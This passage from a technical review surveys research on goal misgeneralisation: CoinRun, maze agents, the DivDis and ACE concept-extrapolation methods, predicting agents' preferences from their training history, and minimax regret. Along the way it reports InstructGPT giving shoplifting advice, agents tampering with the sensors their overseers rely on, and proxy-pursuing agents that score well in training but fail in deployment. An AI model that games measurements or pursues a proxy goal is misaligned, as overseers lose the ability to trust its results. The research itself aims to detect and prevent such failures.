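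The other model, InstructGPT, was fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This could be goal misgeneralisation if the fine-tuning included few harmful requests, because giving an informative answer would then have earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. However, InstructGPT's developers had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred the harmful answers, the reward itself was wrong and this was not goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

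The problem can occur without a neural network. In a toy example, a program infers a customer's tastes from past flight bookings, all of which were non-stop. The customer dislikes stops, high prices and night flights, but the bookings fit equally well with someone who dislikes stops and enjoys high prices and night flights. A program that settles on the second description will book an expensive non-stop night flight.

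### What the agents represent

An agent that runs past a coin may represent the coin internally without using that representation, or may not represent it at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that an agent trained on CoinRun did not represent the coin. An expert supplied the agent's next action whenever the agent was uncertain. This happened most often at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Providing help at random moments worked significantly better than providing it when the agent was uncertain.

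The researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The controller that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal activity called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second controller scored very well by calling the expert near ledges, and a faint coin signal would have helped it little.

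Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, so a single proxy goal is too simple a description of it. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent with the cheese in a corner region of 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes selected because the paths to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby. Straight-line distance also seemed to matter, although walls make it a poor guide to the length of the route.

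Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. The move changed in only 11% of cases when the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values could send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to it.

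The difference between the two games may come from training. In CoinRun, the agent could rely on the wall and ignore the coin. In the 5 × 5 region, the cheese's position varied from maze to maze, so the agent had to locate it. Agents trained with the cheese in a region only one or two squares across did not pursue it outside the top right of the maze.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that searching for goals inside networks is misguided, because many different networks can realise the same goal. The paper reports a failed attempt to train a classifier to tell, from the weights of up to 1,000 small networks each trained on one of two tasks, which task each had learned. This is a good reason to doubt that goals can be recognised from raw weights. Mini and colleagues instead examined the activity of one working network and changed it to see what the agent would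 do. Their results show that a particular network can contain a usable representation of a target, even if other networks represent it differently.

Researchers have begun to combine such methods with behavioural tests of language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a model navigating a grid. The researchers could decode a rough map of where the model and the goal were from the model's internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before moving, its activity shifted from encoding this spatial information towards encoding its next action.

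If people can read an agent's policy directly, they may find a problem before running any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree on a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution for that one layout, not a general way of reaching the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but by the definition of Shah and colleagues it is closer to a capability failure.

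## Using unlabelled examples to tell two candidate concepts apart

Moving the coin in CoinRun separates "get the coin" from "go right", even when nobody says which goal the reward was for. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI have built a training method on this idea. It uses unlabelled examples to find concepts that could explain the labelled ones, and leaves the choice between them until later.

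The aim, called concept extrapolation, is to take a concept, feature or goal defined in a narrow context and extend it safely to a more general one (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023, *Concept Extrapolation*). The paper gives the example of death, which people before the 20th century defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then heart surgery made it possible to stop a patient's heart without the other two following. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Extending the concept means finding a new definition, such as brain death, that preserves as much of the old meaning as possible.

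### Two classifiers from one set of labels

Aligned AI demonstrated its method on pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one, so the labels could refer to either expression or colour. Ordinary training favours colour, which is much simpler to detect than the shape of a mouth. The unlabelled pictures mixed the expressions and colours. The company reported that its algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), produced a classifier for each concept despite the large difference in simplicity, though it gave no measure of that difference.

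The general approach is older than ACE. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads. Each head gives its own answer. All the heads learn to label the labelled data correctly, and a penalty discourages them from giving related answers on the unlabelled data. The full loss is

labelling errors + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance

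where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designer chooses. For two heads, the mutual information is

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

summed over each possible answer *a* from the first head and *b* from the second, where *p* is the share of unlabelled examples that get those answers. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The imbalance term keeps each head's overall proportions of answers close to those the designer expects, so that a head can't simply call every unlabelled face happy.

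Simply rewarding disagreement would not be enough. One head could read the bar and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled face, and both would still be using colour. Mutual information is high in that case, because each answer determines the other. With equal numbers of happy and sad answers, the penalty works out as follows:

| What the two heads use | Half the unlabelled faces mixed | A tenth mixed |
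|---|---|---|
| Both use the bar | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One uses the bar, the other the expression | 0 | 0.37 |

As with the wolves and huskies, the rules "happy if smiling and red" and "happy if smiling or red" also fit the labels. When half the faces are mixed, this pair has a mutual information of about 0.08 and its answers are unevenly split, so the loss is lower for the pair a person would want.

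The second stage is to choose a head. A person can label a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets more of them right. Alternatively, a person can choose by looking at a heat map of the image regions each head relies on, which requires no new labels.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images that paired a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. When the pairs were mixed, existing methods identified the vehicle only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, which shows how strongly a network can favour the simpler cue. DivDis scored over 75%, and one label was enough to choose the better head. In another test, all the labelled waterbirds were on water and all the land birds on land. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. It also helped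 when nobody had deliberately made the data ambiguous. On tumour images from a hospital outside the labelled data, it scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

### How much the heads should disagree

The table of penalties also shows a weakness. When only a tenth of the faces are mixed, the right pair of classifiers still incurs a penalty of 0.37, and the heads can reduce it by disagreeing about unambiguous faces.

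Aligned AI turned this harder case into a test in 2022 with *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Its faces had the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them instead of a coloured bar. Two classifiers that both relied on the word would average 75%, scoring 100% on words and 50% on expressions. The company's own method scored 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled faces were mixed, while DivDis tended to work best when about half were mixed.

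Koen Holtman, commenting on the benchmark, thought the task was really clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled faces into four groups, match two of them to the labelled data, and assign the other two in both possible ways. Aligned AI replied that the benchmark was a toy model for monitoring deployed systems, and that engineers who knew the subject would still design the underlying system. This reply doesn't refute Holtman's main point, which is that the method works on new combinations that are already present in the data and fall into fairly distinct groups.

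Aligned AI at first kept ACE proprietary. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version that asks for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled examples. The designer sets a minimum for the share of mixed examples. Suppose it is 10%, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement, and a batch contains 100 unlabelled faces. ACE picks the five faces most likely to get "happy" from the first head and "sad" from the second, and the five most likely to get the reverse. Each of the first five adds

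−log *p*₁(happy) − log *p*₂(sad)

to the loss, which trains the heads to disagree about those faces more confidently. The other 90 add nothing. If 30 of the faces really are mixed, 15 of each kind, the right pair of classifiers incurs no penalty. But with a minimum of 40%, ACE would pick 20 of each kind, and at least five of each would be unmixed faces that the heads should agree on.

Daniels and colleagues proved that the right pair minimises ACE's loss as long as the minimum share of mixed examples is not set too high. The right pair minimises DivDis's loss at only one share of mixed examples, which is 50% when the categories are balanced. D-BAT pushes for disagreement on every unlabelled example, and the right pair minimises its loss only when all of those examples are mixed.

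They also tested the methods on the standard bird dataset, in which a few labelled birds do appear on the "wrong" background. The labels named only the type of bird, so one head had to learn to recognise the background without labels for it.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
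| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE did best with a minimum of 50%, about the true share in this dataset, and lost much of its advantage at 10%. In a new application, the true share would be unknown. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data starts to climb, but they admit they used the correct answers to help choose their threshold for this.

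### From a concept to a goal

ACE can be applied to a game by treating "situations that earn a reward" as a concept. In *CoinRun*, the agent first trained in the usual way. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

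A person then saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the coin reward. A "prudent" version did without the person and pursued the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels:

| Agent | Information from the new kind of level | Levels in which it got the coin |
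|---|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | none | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | none | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | unlabelled images | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. This is good evidence that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because only the ACE agent had extra practice in the new levels. An agent given the same practice but rewarded for going right would have shown how much the practice alone contributed. The method used almost no new reward information, but it needed access to the changed environment before the test.

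The experiment partly supports the claim that one method can serve both concepts and goals. ACE extended the reward function, but ordinary reinforcement learning still had to turn that reward into behaviour. If the ACE agent had been trained on its coin reward only in the old levels, going right would have earned as much as before. So the method can clarify what a goal means in a new setting, but the agent still needs training situations in which pursuing a different goal earns less.

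Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem closer to overseeing AI systems. Sensors or other measurements report whether an outcome is good, but an agent may have tampered with them. The two concepts "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" correspond to the bar and the smile. Since tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, ACE needed only one kind of disagreement between them. On one of two language-model tasks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing detector, which scored 0.985 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the other task, it did worse than that detector. The existing detector relies on contradictions between measurements, and ACE does not, so ACE might still work against an agent that tampers without leaving contradictions.

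### When the candidates are wrong

Aligned AI and its collaborators produced all of these ACE results. An independent study of ACE's two predecessors, DivDis and D-BAT, shows where the general approach can fail. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the misleading cue agreed with the true one in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the data moved away from the mixture that suited each method best. When the two cues always agreed, both methods did no better than chance, because no unlabelled example separated the candidates. ACE works across a wider range of mixtures but has the same limit, because when the cues always agree, any minimum rate of disagreement above zero forces the heads to disagree where they shouldn't.

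Armstrong accepts that the method depends on what the unlabelled data contain. In his AXRP interview, he described images with one handwritten digit above another, either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature. If the unlabelled images pair a 0 with a 1, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. A different distinction would be useful if the images recombined the left and right halves of digits. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing models without a separate unlabelled set, but the designer then has less control over which distinctions the models learn.

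The intended concept may also be missing from the candidates. Suppose the smiling faces were also slightly brighter than the frowning ones. One head might learn the bar and the other the brightness, and a person could then only choose between two wrong classifiers. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can disagree because of such unrelated features. Benoit and colleagues found that the candidates depend heavily on the network's architecture and earlier training. Using the second-best option instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. They could also choose unlabelled data that made one architecture generalise well and another do no better than chance, then reverse the result with different data.

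Armstrong thinks finding the right candidate is a bigger problem than choosing it. He says that if an AI is undecided between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the problem is already solved. He calls asking a person a stopgap for present systems, and does not expect it to work for AIs much more capable than people.

A current language model can also fail to consider the right candidate. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities*, tested Claude Fable 5 with the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's prompt described the chicken as a "small pale fellow" whom Diogenes held by the neck and called too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and never suggested that he might be a chicken. This was a single, misleading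 prompt, but choosing between candidates could not have corrected the answer if "chicken" was not among them.

There can also be too many candidates. If three yes-or-no features always agree in training, the labels determine the answer for only two of the eight possible inputs, so 64 rules fit. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a simple two-dimensional task, which together covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. But on harder image tasks, Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads.

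Armstrong suggests satisfying many candidates at once, for example by adding up the logarithms of their scores. An extra unit then counts for less under a candidate that already scores highly, so the system has little reason to neglect the others. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some candidates are exact opposites. For example, the past behaviour of someone who has always wanted a higher bank balance is also consistent with wanting a lower one after some arbitrary date. Armstrong agreed that combining scores does not work for directly opposed values, and called his proposal a placeholder. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it, just as people predict that the physical world will go on as before.

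## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

A designer who could predict which goal an agent would learn might change the training in advance, instead of choosing between candidate goals afterwards as with ACE. One obstacle is the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. Two agents that differ only in their seed can pursue different goals.

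### Agents that differ only in their seed

The maze agent learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to go by colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023), investigated the cause and found a weakness in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so often only one of the two objects was visible to the agent.

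Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with mazes of 5 × 5 squares, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They usually trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so the researchers could tell a changed preference from a loss of skill.

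Most of the first 100 agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, probably because of how images encode colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem but not a green line. One that relies on the green channel can detect both, and the researchers suggest that these were the agents that chose the line.

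To test this explanation, they replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones and trained 100 more agents on a yellow line. When given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly as many agents preferred red as green, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines, which indicates the channel it relied on, accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line.

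Colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which shows up in only one channel against black, so the researchers expected no misgeneralisation. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not say why. Some outcomes were also very rare. Only one of 512 agents trained on a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

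### Scoring an agent's preferences

In May 2026, researchers varied what agents trained on and looked for regularities across the training histories. They trained 298 agents in mazes of 8 × 8 squares, all with the PPO algorithm and the same type of convolutional network. The goal was an object in one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then on another. In some histories the maze also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal.

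The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. For each pair, the researchers recorded how often each agent reached each object and how often it reached neither.

They summarised the results with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. Each object has a score *V*, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

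1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

The researchers treated "neither" as a competitor with a score of zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60% of episodes, B in 20% and neither in 20%. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three contests. A beats B 75% of the time, A beats "neither" 75% of the time, and B beats "neither" 50% of the time. The scores that fit these results are 191 for A and 0 for B. The agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

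A single score per object would be a poor summary if an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check for such cycles, the researchers fitted each agent's scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Most agents therefore had a fairly consistent order of preference that extended to colours and shapes they had never trained on.

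### What earlier training leaves behind

The researchers also averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as everything red or every cross. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence of all the trained features, probably because the maze walls were black.

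Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and valued crosses as well. To rule out a preference for those features that didn't come from training, the researchers compared agents whose histories differed only in the feature in question. Agents valued features that had appeared only in their first goal much more than agents that had never trained on those features did. This is less surprising if the second stage has no distractors, because an agent that never meets its old goal alongside the new one loses nothing by continuing to value it.

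Existing preferences also limited what an agent learned next. If an agent had already trained on a red object of another shape, further training on a red cross made it value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. As a result, reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

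*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes, in a simpler setting, a mechanism that could produce this inhibition. Researchers trained a small classifier on points in two dimensions. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight boundary could separate the two classes, the network relied on the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several changes to the training method did not alter this. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, the example provides little signal for learning another. In the same way, an agent that already pursues red things will reach a red cross without learning much about crosses. The agents' training curves support this explanation. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some histories they did not drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

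Another possibility is that the networks had become worse at learning anything new. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents can overfit their first experiences so badly that they fail to learn from later data, even when those data are good enough to learn from. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work attributes the loss of learning ability to measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding. But a general loss of this kind should weaken new preferences whether or not the two goals share a feature. In the mazes, order mattered strongly only when they did, which fits gradient starvation better.

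### Simulating the training

The researchers then tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them.

Let *w* be the list of ten numbers. The method describes an object by a list *φ*, which has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The agent's value for the object is

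*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *S*, the saliency matrix, is a 10 × 10 table. In the simplest case, *S* has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, and these determine how strongly training on each feature affects its value. The value of a red cross is then the value of red plus the value of a cross. The other entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another. In the fitted version, for example, training on diamonds also makes circles more valuable.

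Values determine choices. If the maze contains only the goal, the simulated agent reaches it with probability *p* = *e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*). Training increases the quantity

*J* = *p* + *τ*[−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)]

The first term rewards the agent for reaching the goal. The second, weighted by *τ*, rewards some randomness in its choices and stops the value from growing forever. The method repeatedly changes *w* in the direction that increases *J* fastest, which is called gradient ascent. For a maze without a distractor, the direction and size of each step are given by

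(1 − *τv*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*ᵀ*φ*

The steps shrink to zero when *v* reaches 1/*τ*, the target value. If there is a second stage, the simulation continues from the first stage's final *w*.

All the steps within a stage go in the same direction, *S*ᵀ*φ*, so a formula can give the approximate end point:

new *w* = old *w* + [(1/*τ* − *v*) / |*S*ᵀ*φ*|²] *S*ᵀ*φ*

Here *v* is the goal's value before the stage begins. All the lists *w* that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it, which is called a projection. A second goal has its own surface, so a longer history is a series of projections.

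An invented example shows how this produces both persistence and inhibition. Suppose shapes have a saliency of 2, colours have a saliency of 1, and the target value is 4. Every number in *w* starts at zero.

The agent first trains on a red cross. The direction *S*ᵀ*φ* is 2 for the cross and 1 for red, and its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5. The goal's value is 4 below its target, so the cross number rises by 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 and the red number by 4/5 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying each increase by its feature's saliency gives values of 3.2 for the cross and 0.8 for red. The cross gets four times as much value as red, although its saliency is only twice as high, because saliency affects both how much a number changes and how much value it contributes.

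Next, the agent trains on a red ring, which already has a value of 0.8 because it is red. It is only 3.2 short of the target, so the ring number rises by 3.2/5 × 2 = 1.28 and the red number by 3.2/5 × 1 = 0.64. The ring is now worth 2.56 and red 1.44. The value of the cross has not changed, because the red ring has no cross.

| Simulated training | Cross | Ring | Red | Choice between a blue cross and a blue ring |
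|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | cross |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.44 | cross |
| Red ring only | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | ring |
| Both goals at once | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | no preference |

The agent that went through both stages trained on a ring most recently, but it still prefers a blue cross to a blue ring. It would choose the cross 64% of the time, the ring 34% and neither 3%. It values the ring less than an agent trained only on the red ring does, because red had already supplied part of the target value.

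The researchers fitted the saliencies by adjusting *S*, *τ* and a common starting value, 57 numbers in all, until the simulated choices best matched about 82,000 observed results, one for each agent and pair. If we ignore the small starting value, the fitted matrix implies that training on a red cross gives about two-thirds of the total value to the cross. Training on a red diamond gives 56% to red, in line with what the agents did.

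Psychologists had found a similar pattern in animals. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then always accompanies the light, the animal learns little about the tone, an effect known as blocking. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this with a rule in which each cue gains strength in proportion to how far all the cues together fall short of predicting the food. Like any model that stores only the current strength of each cue, the rule cannot explain two effects that appear after an animal stops responding because the food no longer comes. The response partly returns after a break, and the animal relearns it faster than it would learn a new one. Latent policy gradients also store only current values, so the method would treat a preference that training had removed like one the agent had never learned. Experiments with at most two stages cannot show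 whether agents would relearn an old preference faster.

### How much of the history matters

The researchers measured errors by comparing the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other or neither) with the observed ones. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. If the agent's true choices are 60%, 20% and 20%, predicting one-third for each outcome gives a loss of 0.148. They compared the full method with simpler ones, including a memoryless version that used only the last stage and an order-blind version that treated the stages as simultaneous:

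| Method | Loss on held-out histories | Loss on two-stage histories after fitting on one-stage histories |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The memoryless version did much worse than the full method, as expected, since early preferences persist. In the invented example, the memoryless version would predict that an agent trained on the red cross and then the red ring does not value crosses.

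The evidence for modelling the order of training is weaker. On held-out histories, the order-blind version's loss was only 0.002 higher, less than the uncertainty in either figure. When the researchers fitted the methods on all the data, the full method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases and the order-blind version in 87.1%. Excluding outcomes in which the agent reached neither object reduced these figures to 79.0% and 78.6%. Order should make no difference for agents with a single stage, and it had little effect on those whose two goals shared no features. The full method had a larger advantage when the methods were fitted only on one-stage histories and then used to predict two-stage ones. This kind of prediction is more useful to a designer planning a new course of training, but even here, taking the first stage into account mattered far more than taking the order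 of the stages into account.

Order might matter even less in longer histories. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied linear models that learn one task after another, which also amounts to a series of projections. They proved that if a single solution fits all the tasks and the tasks come in random order, the model's errors on earlier tasks fade over a long enough sequence, even if no task is repeated. In the invented example, returning to the red cross for a third stage would reduce the cross's lead over the ring from 0.64 to 0.13. Nobody has tested whether the maze agents follow this prediction.

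Assuming that feature values simply add up makes the fit to agents' choices measurably worse. The best additive scores, fitted separately to each agent's observed choices, had a loss of 0.125. Giving every object its own value reduced the loss to 0.092, though some of that gain probably comes from having more parameters. An agent may therefore value a red cross more or less than the sum of its values for red and cross. The full method's loss on the same data was 0.151, close to the best additive result, even though it had only 57 parameters for all 298 agents instead of ten for each one.

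The experiments used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The preference for shapes may come from the convolutional network, and a different architecture would need a newly fitted saliency matrix. The method also relies on a known list of features. That list is obvious for coloured shapes, but researchers who predict how traits spread in language models first have to decide what to measure.

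### What the seed still decides

Prediction from training history worked in 2026, although the 2023 results seem to rule it out. If 100 agents with the same training split evenly between a red line and a green one, their shared history cannot be used to predict which line a particular agent will choose. The 2026 researchers trained only one agent for each history, so they did not measure how much the seed mattered. Each feature appeared in many histories, and averaging its scores partly evened out chance differences between agents. The researchers argue that this variety served a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is true for the averages, but they do not show how reliable a prediction is for a single agent.

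Preferences can be predictable across random seeds if the seed changes the strength of a preference more often than its direction. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and reached nearly identical accuracy. Each classifier then had to match an object either to one of the same shape or to one of the same colour. On average, the networks chose the shape 62.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. All of them leaned towards shape, but the strength of the preference varied between networks and during each network's training.

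The seed should therefore matter most when two features are almost equally easy to learn. Suppose the seed shifts the difference between two values by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. After training on the red cross alone, the invented agent values the cross 2.4 more than red, and the seed would almost never reverse that preference. After the second stage, it values the cross only 0.64 more than the ring, so about one agent in ten would prefer the ring. The red and green channels of a yellow line may start out nearly equal, so the seed would determine which one the agent prefers.

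This could also explain why agents seemed to favour colour in 2023 and shape in 2026, although the later agents favoured red over the diamond shape. The line and the gem may have been less distinctive to the network than a cross, but the two studies also used different networks and mazes. Training several agents with different seeds on each 2026 history would show how much of the remaining error comes from chance and how much from the model.

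When the random seed determines how a network generalises, researchers can examine the trained network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could check the nesting or just compare the counts. The two rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but incorrect nesting. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the seed.

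*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that, with some random seeds, language models kept switching between competing rules on unfamiliar inputs during training, while their accuracy on familiar inputs stayed stable. Predicting which rule such a network will follow requires knowing when training stops, even if the seed and the rest of the training history are known.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on any of the new strings. They looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, picked out the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule, and adding the attention patterns gave better predictions than using the training settings alone. But the heads did not always help the network apply the rule. When the researchers forced all the heads to spread their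 attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, while networks with another type followed it more often.

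## How often training must separate the intended goal from its proxy

A designer who cannot predict which goal an agent will learn can still add training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward than pursuing the right one. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated how rare such situations can be before training fails, and whether a program can find them and use them more often.

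### Levels that separate two goals

Suppose a mouse is meant to find the cheese in a maze but has learned to go to the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the mouse still earns the reward and has no reason to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal also achieves the intended goal perfectly. In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible reward by more than a set amount, *C*. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. The exceptions are mazes where walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese, so no behaviour earns any reward.

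A share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to 0, and does the most damage when β is close to 1.

The researchers measure failure by regret, which for a single level is

regret = best possible average reward − the agent's average reward

In the mazes, each step of delay multiplies the reward for the cheese by 0.999. If the cheese is 21 steps away, the best possible reward is 0.999²⁰, or 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns 0, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese is walled off, the best possible reward is 0, so the regret is also 0.

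### How a high average can hide the wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward over the training levels. Take three invented agents, with rewards between 0 and 1 and 1% distinguishing levels in training:

| Agent | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Training average | Average if every deployment level is distinguishing | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
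| Pursues the intended goal perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pursues the intended goal a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always follows the proxy | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy agent averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. This is higher than the clumsy agent's average, although the proxy agent would earn nothing in deployment.

The first theorem generalises this example. Training never finds the exact optimum, so we assume it may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best average there by more than β × *C*. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. A proxy agent loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it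 loses more than *C* on a share β of the levels.

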